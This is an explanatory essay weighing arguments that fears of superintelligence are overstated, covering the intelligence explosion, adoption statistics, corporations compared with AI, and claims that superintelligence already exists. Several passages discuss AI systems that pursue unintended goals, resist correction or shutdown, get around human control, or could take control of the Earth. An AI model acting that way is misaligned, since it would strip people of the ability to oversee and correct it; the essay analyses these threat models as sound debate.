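# Arguments that fears of superintelligence are overstated: "it is already here" and "it is too far off"

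## What "singularity", "superintelligence" and "existential risk" mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect, usually a machine, far more capable than any human. Since at least the 1960s, people have argued about whether anyone could build one, how soon, and what would happen to everyone else afterwards. Some think the outcome could include human extinction. A popular reply is that such fears are overstated, and it takes two main forms. One is that the great change has already arrived in everyday forms and people are living with it; the writer Nisha Talagala, for example, claims that the tipping point is already here. The other is that superintelligence is too far off to matter now.

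Both replies lean on a few words that different writers have used for different things.

### Superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The intellect has to be broad, so a chess computer such as IBM's Deep Blue does not qualify, however well it plays. It also has to exceed human performance by a large margin, so a machine that only equalled the best specialist in every field would not qualify either.

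A system can count as superintelligent without being conscious. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) measures intelligence only by behaviour for his argument because, he reasons, a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had an inner life. He distinguishes three levels. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, close to what people now call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The scale only makes sense if intelligence is a single quantity, and Chalmers grants that someone might deny this.

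In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished between weak and strong superhumanity. A human-level mind running a million times faster than ours would have "weak superhumanity". A mind with "strong superhumanity" would be better, not just faster, though Vinge admitted that he could not describe it precisely. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight.

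### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

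He also thought that if engineers could build a machine with a normal human intellect, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". Bostrom made a similar guess in an earlier essay, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Reaching human-level AI seemed to him much harder than advancing beyond it, so the final step might take days rather than years.

The loop in Good's argument is called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's work makes the next system better at the same work. Such a loop can run without exploding. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the explosive case, in which each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, to a nuclear chain reaction. If the average is only one half,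 the first improvement leads to half an improvement, then a quarter, and so on, and the series dies out with a total of two improvements. If the average is above one, the series keeps growing until it meets some outside limit, such as the laws of physics. Yudkowsky called the enhancement of intelligence a classic tipping point, which in the strict sense is a threshold beyond which a change continues without further push.

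Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* later split the loop into three, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology, or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a new chip factory. On this account, an explosion might run on software alone, or might also need better chips, or all three loops, so the word "explosion" does not imply a particular speed.

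Chalmers separates a further idea, the speed explosion. Let computers double in speed for every two years of their designers' working time, and let the designers be machines that run on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, so the quantity would reach infinity at a finite date. Mathematicians would call that a singularity, and this is about the only place in the subject where the word fits exactly. As Chalmers says, physics rules out infinitely many doublings, and the real process would have to level off somewhere.

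### Three senses of "singularity"

Most people who use the word mean something looser. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) lists nine meanings from the literature. One is literally infinite progress, which he said few writers, if any, find plausible. He regretted that the term sounds mathematical, because this had led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Most of the nine meanings fall into three groups.

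In the first group the singularity simply is the intelligence explosion: machines improve machines, and superintelligence results. Chalmers calls this the core sense.

A second group of writers uses "singularity" to mean a point past which the future can't be predicted. Vinge described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In his account, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would cause it, whether through computers, networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He reasoned that people forecast the future by imagining what people will do, and that this method fails once cleverer beings make the decisions. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong version of this idea with chess. To know where Deep Blue will move, you would have to play at its level. He calls this the "event horizon" school, after the boundary of a black hole, past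 which an outside observer sees nothing.

The third sense is fast technical change in general. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so rapidly, and with such deep effects, that human life is irreversibly different afterwards. Superintelligent machines may bring about such a period, but a period could meet the definition without them. The definition is therefore wider than Kurzweil's forecast in the same book that machine intelligence would match human intelligence within a quarter century and then far surpass it. The mathematician John von Neumann used the term similarly in the 1950s, when he talked with his colleague Stanislaw Ulam about ever-accelerating progress and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge, who reprinted Ulam's account of the conversation, judged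 that von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress.

Vinge himself did not use the word that broadly. He wrote that superhuman intellect was "the essence of the Singularity" and that without it there would be only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed.

Yudkowsky thought these differences matter. In their mild forms, the three ideas support one another: change is speeding up, superhuman minds would make the future strange, and intelligence can be used to improve itself. In their strong forms, they contradict one another. A forecaster who draws a smooth exponential curve out to 2099 is claiming to predict a world that the event-horizon school calls unpredictable. The forecaster is also assuming that the curve keeps its slope after machines take over the research, which an intelligence explosion would rule out. Refuting the smooth curves therefore doesn't refute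 Good's argument. Similarly, someone who observes that computers have already changed daily life at great speed may be right that a singularity in the general sense is under way, but this isn't evidence of machines that redesign themselves beyond human understanding.

In ordinary use, "the singularity" usually means the point at which machines exceed human intelligence and improve themselves so fast that people can no longer predict or control the result. That is the safest reading when the word appears without a qualifier.

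### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second half covers futures in which people survive but can never recover what they have lost, for example under a permanent worldwide tyranny. Because the loss must be permanent, a war or pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people could fall outside the definition if the survivors could rebuild.

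Some people fear that engineers may build very capable systems that pursue goals their makers or users did not intend, and that people may then be unable to correct these systems or switch them off. Specialists call the pursuit of such unintended goals misalignment. Good's proviso about docility already implied this worry. The Singularity Institute, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was then called, attributed the danger to indifference rather than malice, because human survival depends on scarce resources that an AI system might use for something else.

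### Four ways for a fear to be overstated

"The fear of superintelligence is overstated" can mean at least four things. The speakers below are invented.

- The event is improbable. "Brains are so unlike computers that no machine will ever out-think us across the board."
- It is far off. "It will come, but my great-grandchildren can deal with it."
- It would be harmless. "Anything that clever will be wise enough to treat us kindly."
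- Other things deserve attention first. "The benefits office's software is cutting off the wrong families this week, so let's fix that before we hold a conference on robot gods."

These claims are logically independent, so any one of them can be true while another is false. A person might give superintelligence a one in fifty chance of ever arriving, yet expect it within ten years if it arrives at all, because they think it depends on whether present methods work. Another might regard it as certain but three centuries away. Harmlessness is independent of both probability and timing, since one can expect a harmless superintelligence next spring or a lethal one in 2300. Someone who thinks superintelligence is likely, close and deadly could still put other problems first, believing that nobody can do anything about this one. Conversely, Chalmers writes that even a small chance of a singularity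 would make it worth thinking about, because of what is at stake.

Earlier writers combined these claims in different ways. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He began his paper by asserting that human survival depended on building one early, though he conceded that its value to the world might be negative. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and he listed physical extinction among the possible results, adding that it might not be the scariest. Both men thought superintelligence was likely and fairly close, but they felt very differently about it. Chalmers, writing in 2010, thought even human-level AI was probable but not soon. He would have been surprised to see it within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat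 over one half.

His version of Good's argument helps to locate each of the four claims. It has three premises:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers's argument concludes that there will be superintelligence before too long. Each step is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further ones, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. Anyone who calls superintelligence improbable has to reject a premise or expect a defeater. Someone who calls it far off may not have to reject anything, because Chalmers lets "before long" mean "within centuries". Someone who expects no harm can accept the conclusion and disagree only about what happens next. Someone who thinks other problems should get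 attention first can hold that view whether or not they accept the argument.

Evidence about one claim is therefore not necessarily evidence about another. The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, which counts against Good's date but doesn't show whether such a machine would be safe. A well-documented case of an algorithm wrongly denying people benefits is a strong reason to fix the algorithm, but no reason to change an estimate of when superintelligence will arrive.

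The same fact can still affect both when people expect superintelligence and whether they expect it at all. Twenty years of stalled research would lead most people to expect it later, and would probably also make them think it less likely ever to happen. Going from a later date to a lower probability needs an argument, though, because a stall might only mean that the field is missing one idea. Wording can also make the two claims hard to distinguish. "Superintelligence is very unlikely this century" sounds like a claim about probability, but a person who says it may mean only that it will arrive after 2100.

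Popular writing against the fear mostly makes two of these claims, that superintelligence is far off and that other things deserve attention first. It less often argues that superintelligence is improbable or would be harmless. The claim that the great change is already here is mainly about attention, although it sounds like the opposite of "far off". It usually leads to the conclusion that people should focus on the AI already in their workplaces and schools instead of waiting for a dramatic event.

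## Talagala's claim that the tipping point is already here

Nisha Talagala is a computer scientist who runs AIClub, a company that teaches children and adults about AI. She earlier co-founded ParallelM, which worked on running machine-learning systems in everyday business use. She also writes about AI for Forbes, according to CogWorld, a think tank that lists her as a member. One of her Forbes columns is titled "Don't Worry About The AI Singularity: The Tipping Point Is Already Here". The column's text was not available, so this account uses only its title.

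Little Bit Human's *The Reality Behind Technological Singularity and Artificial Intelligence Takeovers* quoted Talagala's title as an example of "dubious assurances", but concluded that the singularity was nothing to be afraid of.

Talagala explained her views at more length in *Nisha Talagala on the four Cs of AI literacy*, an interview with Ross Dawson released in May 2025 on his podcast *Humans + AI*.

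### Talagala's views in the interview

"AI has been all around you for quite a long time," Talagala told Dawson. In her account, only a few true believers worked on AI during the AI winter. Then computers became powerful enough, the internet supplied the data, and companies such as Google could run very big experiments. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in late 2022, mattered mainly because it was easy to use. The earlier GPT models were already pretty good, she said, but users had to phrase a question as an unfinished sentence for the model to complete. Once anyone could simply ask, the growth "fed on itself", with more excitement, data and computing power.

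Dawson had asked Talagala where AI stood in relation to humans. She doubted that anyone would ever know whether developers had reached AGI, because people may never agree on a definition. She pointed instead to other milestones, saying that AI systems already outscored people on most standardised tests and that the public systems of spring 2025 rivalled PhD students she had worked with. She called "picking a fight with the tools" unwise and concluded that people should prepare for tools as capable as they are, and in some areas more capable, and work out how to collaborate with them.

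Talagala still sees a risk for professionals. She described each professional's value as the gap between a floor, where they stand now, and a ceiling, the most they imagine their job could be. AI is raising the floor quickly. She said AI will catch up with anyone who doesn't look for bigger things to do, and that "it's only a matter of time".

### The argument in three steps

The title suggests an argument like this:

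1. AI's spread has passed a tipping point.
2. What is already here deserves attention before what may come.
3. So people shouldn't worry about the singularity.

This argument is a reconstruction, and Talagala may never have put it this way. In the interview she talked about teaching and work, not about whether to fear a singularity. But many people who say that AI is "already here" seem to reason along these lines, so the argument is worth testing whether or not it is hers.

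### Two ways for a technology to spread

A tipping point, in the strict sense, is the point after which a change continues on its own instead of dying out when the pushing stops. Two simple models of adoption show what this adds to the idea of fast growth.

Let x be the share of people or firms that use some technology, so that x = 0.08 means 8%. In the first model, the share changes at the rate

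dx/dt = r x(1 − x)(x − c)

The positive number r sets the overall pace. The factor x represents the people who already use the technology and can show it to others, and 1 − x represents the people left to win over. When x is below the threshold c, the last factor is negative and the share falls.

Suppose c = 0.10. At a share of 8%, the rate is r × 0.08 × 0.92 × (−0.02), or about −0.0015r, so the share eventually shrinks to zero. At 12%, the rate is r × 0.12 × 0.88 × 0.02, or about +0.0021r, so the share grows until everyone uses the technology. A messaging app might behave like this, because people delete it if they can't find their friends on it. If the company paid people to join until the share rose from 8% to 12%, it could then stop paying and the app would keep growing.

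The second model leaves out the threshold:

dx/dt = r x(1 − x)

This is the logistic equation, which produces an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Any positive share grows, whether it is 12%, 8% or 0.1%. The curve has no tipping point, although someone who watched only the steep part might well think they had seen one.

Growth feeds on itself in both models because both contain the factor x. Talagala's remark that the growth after ChatGPT "fed on itself" is therefore compatible with both. Fast growth does not distinguish them either. In the threshold model, growth is slowest around the threshold, because x − c is close to zero there, so almost nothing might seem to happen for a while after a real tipping point. With the same r, a share of 12% grows fifty times more slowly in the threshold model than in the logistic one.

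To show that there was a threshold, a researcher would need different evidence, such as towns or industries where AI use started low and died out, and similar ones where it started a little higher and took off. A researcher could also find a place where the push stopped and see whether use kept growing.

### How far AI has spread

The longest regular series on AI in American business comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% did by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau broadened its question from using AI "in producing goods or services" to using it in any business function, and the figure jumped to between 17% and 18%. Poleg, who charts the series in *Firms using AI*, attributes the jump to the new definition rather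 than new users.

The newer series has risen steadily, from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4, 2026. These figures come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by Kent Applied, a consultancy that republishes the Census figures.

ChatGPT has grown much faster. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site ITHome, lists the weekly user numbers OpenAI has announced since 2023. The table shows them beside the Census figures for roughly the same dates.

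| Date | US firms using AI | ChatGPT weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 3.7% (narrow question) | 100 million |
| Late 2025 | about 10% (narrow question) | 800 million |
| February 2026 | 18.2% (broad question) | over 900 million |
| Late August 2026 | 23.2% (broad question) | over 1 billion |
| Around the start of October 2026 | 24.6% (broad question) | 1.2 billion |

The ChatGPT numbers are OpenAI's own, and their growth has been uneven. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reported in late July that the company had aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It passed that mark in August 2026 and claimed another 200 million by late September, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. In early December, OpenAI still put the figure at more than 1.2 billion.

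A rough calculation suggests that the numbers in the Census series could come from a process with no tipping point. In the logistic model, the ratio of users to non-users, x/(1 − x), grows exponentially at rate r. That ratio rose from 0.038 in September 2023 to 0.111 in late 2025, which implies an r of about 0.5 a year. On the broader question, it rose from 0.209 to 0.326 in under eleven months, which also implies an r of about 0.5. A single logistic rate is therefore enough to describe both periods. But the agreement may be partly luck, since the two questions measure different things, and endpoints alone can't establish the shape of a curve.

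Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted two straight lines to the older series and found that growth sped up around August 2024, from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year. He estimated the date of the change from the data, and he calls the result exploratory. Growth can also speed up without a tipping point. A logistic curve with r = 0.5, which has no threshold, steepens over the same range, from 1.8 points a year at a share of 3.7% to 4.5 points at 10%, though less sharply than Poleg's trend.

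This survey has no AI figures from before September 2023, when the bureau began asking about AI, so firms could already have passed a threshold below 3.7% by then.

Short-run movements are an even poorer guide. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data that seemed to show AI use falling among large companies. Willison (2026) updated the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. On the broader question, the share of companies with at least 250 employees that used AI had risen from around 30% in February 2026 to around 40% in October. But use among firms with fewer than 20 employees did not change significantly between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

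Surveys also give very different values for x depending on what they count. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, compared three surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and about 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI in some form. These figures differ mainly because most firms are tiny, while most people work for bigger ones, which use AI more. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports an even higher figure, 86%, from a survey of 2,473 alumni of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses, but only 15% had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

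Even if someone proved that AI adoption has a threshold at 10%, it would matter whose adoption they meant and how it was measured. In the autumn of 2025, American firms were close to 10% on the narrow question and well above it on the broad one, though the firms themselves had not changed.

The first step of the argument also needs growth to continue "without further push", and AI has had a very big push. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, but only a little over 100 million people, about one in twelve, pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Nobody knows how many of the others would stay if OpenAI ended the free version.

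This may be too strict a reading of a headline. In everyday speech, "the tipping point is already here" can just mean that AI is now common and isn't going away, and the first step is well supported if read that way. Firms have also become fairly good at predicting their own use. TechInformed describes a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis in which over 20% of businesses expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. The looser claim is enough for the rest of the argument, so a defender of Talagala's title could drop the strict one without weakening the argument much.

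### Does what is already here come first?

There are decent reasons to give priority to AI that already exists. People can observe it, find out where it fails, and check whether a remedy works. Mistakes with it also harm people today.

But presence isn't the same as importance. Imagine a town with a pothole in every street and an old dam upstream. The potholes are certainly already here, while the dam may never fail. Few residents would want the council to fill every pothole before paying an engineer to look at the dam. To choose sensibly, the council would have to ask how likely a failure is, how much damage it would do, and whether an inspection this year would help. Knowing that potholes are everywhere answers none of these questions. (A separate argument, that fear of future AI draws resources away from people it harms now, gives a more specific reason to put present problems first.)

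AI's current effects are also less obvious than its widespread use. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but that executives themselves used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. Tabarrok notes a similar result from the Census, in which 95.7% of firms said in the winter of 2025–26 that AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months. Some writers treat such slow effects as a reason for calm in themselves. The slow effects also weaken the argument that present AI is urgent because it is everywhere.

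The executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with productivity rising by 1.4% and employment falling by 0.7% on average. These forecasts could justify paying attention to present AI before most of its effects arrive, but the second step of the argument was supposed to give lower priority to what may happen in the future.

Even if we accept the second step, the word "before" only sets an order of priority. It doesn't imply that the later thing is harmless or that nobody should be working on it.

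### From adoption to "don't worry"

The conclusion would not follow even if both earlier steps were true. Adoption is how many people use AI, while superintelligence is a matter of what an AI system can do, and a system can have one without the other. Calculators are on nearly every phone but are not superintelligent, and a superintelligent machine could be dangerous while running in a single building with no customers. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, as Chalmers sets it out, has no premise about the number of users.

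A change in US government terminology unintentionally illustrates the point. An executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order's text, as reported in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, defines the new term as the technologies that existing law already calls artificial intelligence. The Census Bureau changed its survey accordingly, and from October 19 it asked businesses whether they had used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. In the first results, 24.2% said yes, and in the next, 25.0% did.

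On paper, a quarter of American firms now use super intelligence, but the new wording did not change what their software could do. The main visible difference was that the share of firms that did not know whether they used the technology rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, though IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* cautions that the data don't establish a cause.

Adoption is different from capability, but it can increase capability, which probably weakens the advice not to worry. Companies can spend the money they earn from paying users on building better systems. Mediasat puts OpenAI's revenue at $10 billion a quarter and Anthropic's at $17 billion in its latest quarter. Talagala herself described part of this loop when she said that ChatGPT's popularity led to more data and computing power. Someone who fears superintelligence could start from her first premise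 and reach the opposite conclusion, that AI has become too popular and profitable to slow down easily.

Her doubts about AGI don't close the gap either. She is probably right that people will keep arguing about whether some system counts as AGI, which is a good reason not to wait for an official announcement. But a system's effects depend on what it can do, whether or not people agree to call it AGI, just as a storm does the same damage whether or not forecasters classify it as a hurricane.

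The claim that the tipping point is "already here" supports "don't worry" only with a further premise. A defender might add that future AI will differ from present AI only in degree, so people who have adjusted to present AI will manage future AI too. That could be true, but adoption figures can't show it. It is also in some tension with Talagala's own expectations, since she thinks the tools will get better "really fast" and may surpass people in some areas.

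### Advice about effort

The title makes more sense as advice about where to put effort now. A teacher with ten free hours this term could spend them reading about superintelligence, which she has almost no power to influence, or studying the AI systems her pupils already use to learn how they work and where they go wrong. The second choice looks better whether she thinks the chance of superintelligence by 2040 is 1% or 50%. This holds even if AI hasn't reached a tipping point, as long as it is common enough to matter in her school.

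Much of what Talagala told Dawson supports this reading. She wants people to ask where an AI system got its data, who paid for it and what they want from its users. In AIClub's classes, children as young as third grade (about eight years old) train a small program to sort happy sentences from sad ones. The teacher then asks them whether the program ever checked that what they taught it was true. It never did, and the teacher next asks what their own responsibility is. This exercise teaches children something useful about current AI that will still be useful if later systems turn out to be far more powerful.

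In the Goldman Sachs survey, about 74% of the business owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees should use it, and 77% of all respondents said more training and resources would help. Talagala sells this kind of training, so she stands to gain from the advice, but the survey suggests the need is real.

The advice suits some people better than others. Engineers who train the most capable models, and officials who write the rules for them, can influence future systems in ways a schoolteacher can't. If they worked only on present uses because AI is already everywhere, they would neglect a part of the problem that few others can work on.

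Talagala's advice to professionals also has a limit. She tells them to raise the ceiling and look for bigger problems as AI takes over the smaller ones. This works only as long as there are bigger problems that people can handle better than AI, or at least usefully alongside it. A superintelligence might leave no such problems.

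## The claim that the singularity has already happened in ordinary forms

Talagala tells readers in the title to look at everyday AI instead of worrying about the singularity. Other writers go further and say that the singularity has already happened, or that superintelligence already exists. Some mean markets and corporations, and others mean the AI systems people use at work. In 2026, several heads of AI companies announced that the singularity had begun or was close.

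Whether something counts as a "singularity" in the ordinary sense depends on whether it exceeds human ability in most domains, whether it improves itself, and whether people have lost the ability to predict or control it.

### Markets and corporations

The statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), published on his website, Bactra, that "The Singularity has happened; we call it 'the industrial revolution'." He thought it was over by the end of 1918. By then, technology had grown exponentially and in ways even geniuses failed to forecast, and daily life had changed beyond recognition. People had also built the self-regulating market and the modern bureaucracy, which were vast, inhuman systems for processing information. These systems tended to expand, and they treated even the people who staffed them as disposable.

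Shalizi called this a "semi-crank pet notion", so it would be unfair to hold him to every word. It describes fast and disorienting change well, and it fits what von Neumann seems to have meant by the term. But the change had no clear threshold. The economist Brad DeLong takes up Shalizi's idea but ends the story almost a century later. He divides it into a stage from 1750 to 1870 that opened up the possibilities and one from 1870 to 2010 that set the patterns.

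The industrial revolution also lacked superhuman minds, which Vinge considered essential to a singularity. Shalizi himself wrote that markets and bureaucracies are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", but never stop calculating.

The software engineer Ramez Naam argued in 2010, in a passage Magnus Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*, that greater-than-human intelligences are all around us. He meant groups of people who work together with software and huge stores of knowledge. His main example was the chip maker Intel, whose engineers use computers to design the next generation of chips. The new chips make the design computers faster, so the software can take over more of the work on the following generation.

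Intel therefore improved itself, but Naam observed that its percentage growth had slowed as it got bigger, as had Google's in revenue, staff and servers. He concluded that positive feedback doesn't always lead to runaway growth, because negative feedback usually slows it.

Naam's examples show that real self-improvement can be undramatic. They may be weak evidence about machines that improve themselves without people, though, because Intel's loop included people, and faster chips did not make those people think faster. In an invented example, a new chip takes 24 months to design, with 18 months of engineers' work and 6 months of computing. If each generation halves only the computing time, successive designs take 24, 21, 19.5 and 18.75 months, and the time never falls below 18. If software also did the engineers' work and each generation halved the total time, the designs would take 24, 12,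 6 and 3 months, as in Chalmers's speed explosion.

Intel's history is evidence about the first case but doesn't show whether the second could happen. Vinding doubts that it could, because even with a million times as many agents working on better software, other bottlenecks such as chip production and energy would soon appear.

Other writers compare corporations with the dangerous AIs in thought experiments. In *Dude you broke the Future*, a 2017 talk, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. The law treats them as persons. They have goals, and they can replace any of their human parts, including the chief executive. Whatever a company sells, it must bring in revenue or it will go bust or be taken over by a competitor. Stross compared this need for revenue with the single goal of the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that would eventually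 turn all the metal in the solar system into paperclips.

Stross does not believe a singularity has happened. He thinks the idea resembles a religion and offers the history of corporations as a better guide to the future.

Another science-fiction writer, Ted Chiang (2017), began *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and might destroy civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang found it odd that such a clever machine would never ask whether its plan was a good idea, but then realised that corporations behave the same way. The people who run them are presumably able to ask, but the market doesn't reward them for it. He concluded that technologists who fear superintelligence are really imagining unchecked capitalism. He was far more worried about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than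 about superintelligence.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that corporations and imagined superintelligences are alike in that both optimise hard for one thing and neglect the rest of what people value. But he thought it very strange to use this likeness as evidence that AI isn't dangerous. He pointed out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody concludes from this that we will never have fusion power.

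Some of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism and used AI only to introduce the subject. That is a fair description of most of the essay. However, Chiang also doubted that the fears "reflect a real threat", and the comparison doesn't support that doubt. It may even count against it, because a system can contain the knowledge that its goal is too narrow and still pursue that goal. Alexander noted that everyone at Facebook knows people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this.

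Corporations partly meet the three conditions for a singularity. A large company can do things no single person can, such as design a microprocessor. But it relies on human thinking, so when one person has to understand a whole problem, the company can do no better than its best employee. Companies improve themselves, though slowly. People often struggle to control companies but can still tax, regulate and dissolve them, and competition puts many out of business. According to Stross, the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, fell from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20.

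### "We survived corporations"

Stross called corporations our current "AI overlords", and Chiang wanted regulators to act. Neither meant to reassure readers, but their comparison of corporations to AI easily becomes a reason not to worry. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2018) summed up Stross's talk as "don't worry about AI", on the grounds that corporations are already the runaway artificial entity. The implied argument is that people have lived with superhuman, self-improving systems for two centuries and survived.

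The comparison with corporations is reassuring only if AI would share the features that made corporations survivable, such as slowness. A company's decisions have to wait while people read documents, hold meetings and sleep. A parliament may take three years to pass a law against a harmful practice, and that is often fast enough because the company can't transform itself much in that time. An AI system that made and carried out plans in minutes would leave lawmakers much less time to respond.

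Corporations also depend on people. Their employees can strike, leak documents or refuse an order, and their customers can go elsewhere. An AI system that could do all of its own work would not depend on employees in this way.

Finally, courts can hold a corporation accountable. Stross mentions that Britain created a register of companies in 1844. A court can punish a registered company's directors and seize its property. A computer program can be copied to another country overnight, and a court can't do much to the program itself. The court has to find the people who run the program, which is hard if nobody admits to running it.

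The comparison offers some comfort about today's most capable AI systems, which run in large data centres owned by identifiable companies and need people to build their chips and supply their power. A superintelligence might not stay that dependent, since by definition it would be much better than people at almost everything, including getting around human control.

Survival is also a low standard. Shalizi's singularity ended in 1918, at the end of a world war that industry had made far more deadly. Its survivors would have good reason to worry about a second singularity.

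### AI systems that are already superhuman at many tasks

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Superintelligence is already here, today* (2026) that current AI is already superintelligent. Asia Times republished the article from his newsletter, Noahpinion.

He says that people a hundred years ago would have counted fast calculation and a good memory as part of intelligence. Once computers became far better than people at both, people reserved the word for things computers couldn't do, such as understanding language or recognising complex patterns. Language models have now reached roughly human level at many of these, and they still have a computer's speed and memory. In a few minutes, an AI system can read an entire scientific literature and extract many of its basic findings, which no human can do. On this view, language models only had to cover the "last mile" to superhuman intelligence.

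Smith's best evidence comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős left about 1,179 conjectures, of which mathematicians have solved around 41%. Smith quotes a report that AI tools had helped to solve about 100 of them since the previous October. Most of this help was a kind of literature search, but in at least two cases a model found an original proof with little human input. The mathematician Terence Tao told The Atlantic that AI systems were very good at going through a long list of obscure problems and solving the easiest ones, which people would never do systematically. This fits Smith's view that the systems reasoned only about as well as a fairly smart human, and were superhuman because of their speed and patience.

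Smith admits that AI's abilities are "jagged", meaning it is still worse than people at some tasks. But he says human abilities are jagged too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people, and his pet rabbit has more sensitive hearing, yet humans took over the planet.

Several readers of Noahpinion were not persuaded. One commented that "superintelligence" normally means a general intelligence more powerful than a human's, which rules out a system well below human level at many common-sense tasks. Another asked why a scientist who had spent months on a project with an AI system was still working at all, since he or she could just tell a superintelligent system to do the job.

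By Bostrom's definition, which requires a large lead in virtually all domains, the readers are right. Smith's point about animals still matters to whether AI is dangerous, because a species can dominate others without being better at everything if it is better at the right things. Humans were better at planning, cooperating and making tools, which mattered more than hearing. To extend the comparison to AI, Smith would have to show that AI leads in abilities like these, since reading quickly may not be enough.

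He thinks AI still lacks three things: permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and full automation of the chain that produces AI. He would bet that with all three, AI could defeat humans and take control of the Earth today. So he doesn't think that present systems can rebuild themselves without people or that people have lost control of them. He recommends restricting at least one of the three if humanity wants to stay in charge.

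Smith's claim that superintelligence is already here isn't meant to reassure. In his February 2026 essay *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, he wrote that AI has taken humanity's destiny mostly out of human hands.

Others make nearly the same claim more calmly. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes in another Noahpinion piece, wrote that superintelligence had arrived and that most people had missed it because it "turned out to be kind of incremental". The same piece quotes Ruxandra Teslo's observation that the world looks "weirdly unchanged". That could mean superintelligence is tamer than people feared, but the world would also look much the same if the systems weren't superintelligent, so the observation can't show that superintelligence is safe.

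### "We are in the singularity"

In May 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in a speech that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". Two months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk wrote much the same thing on X, in reply to a post about recent advances in AI.

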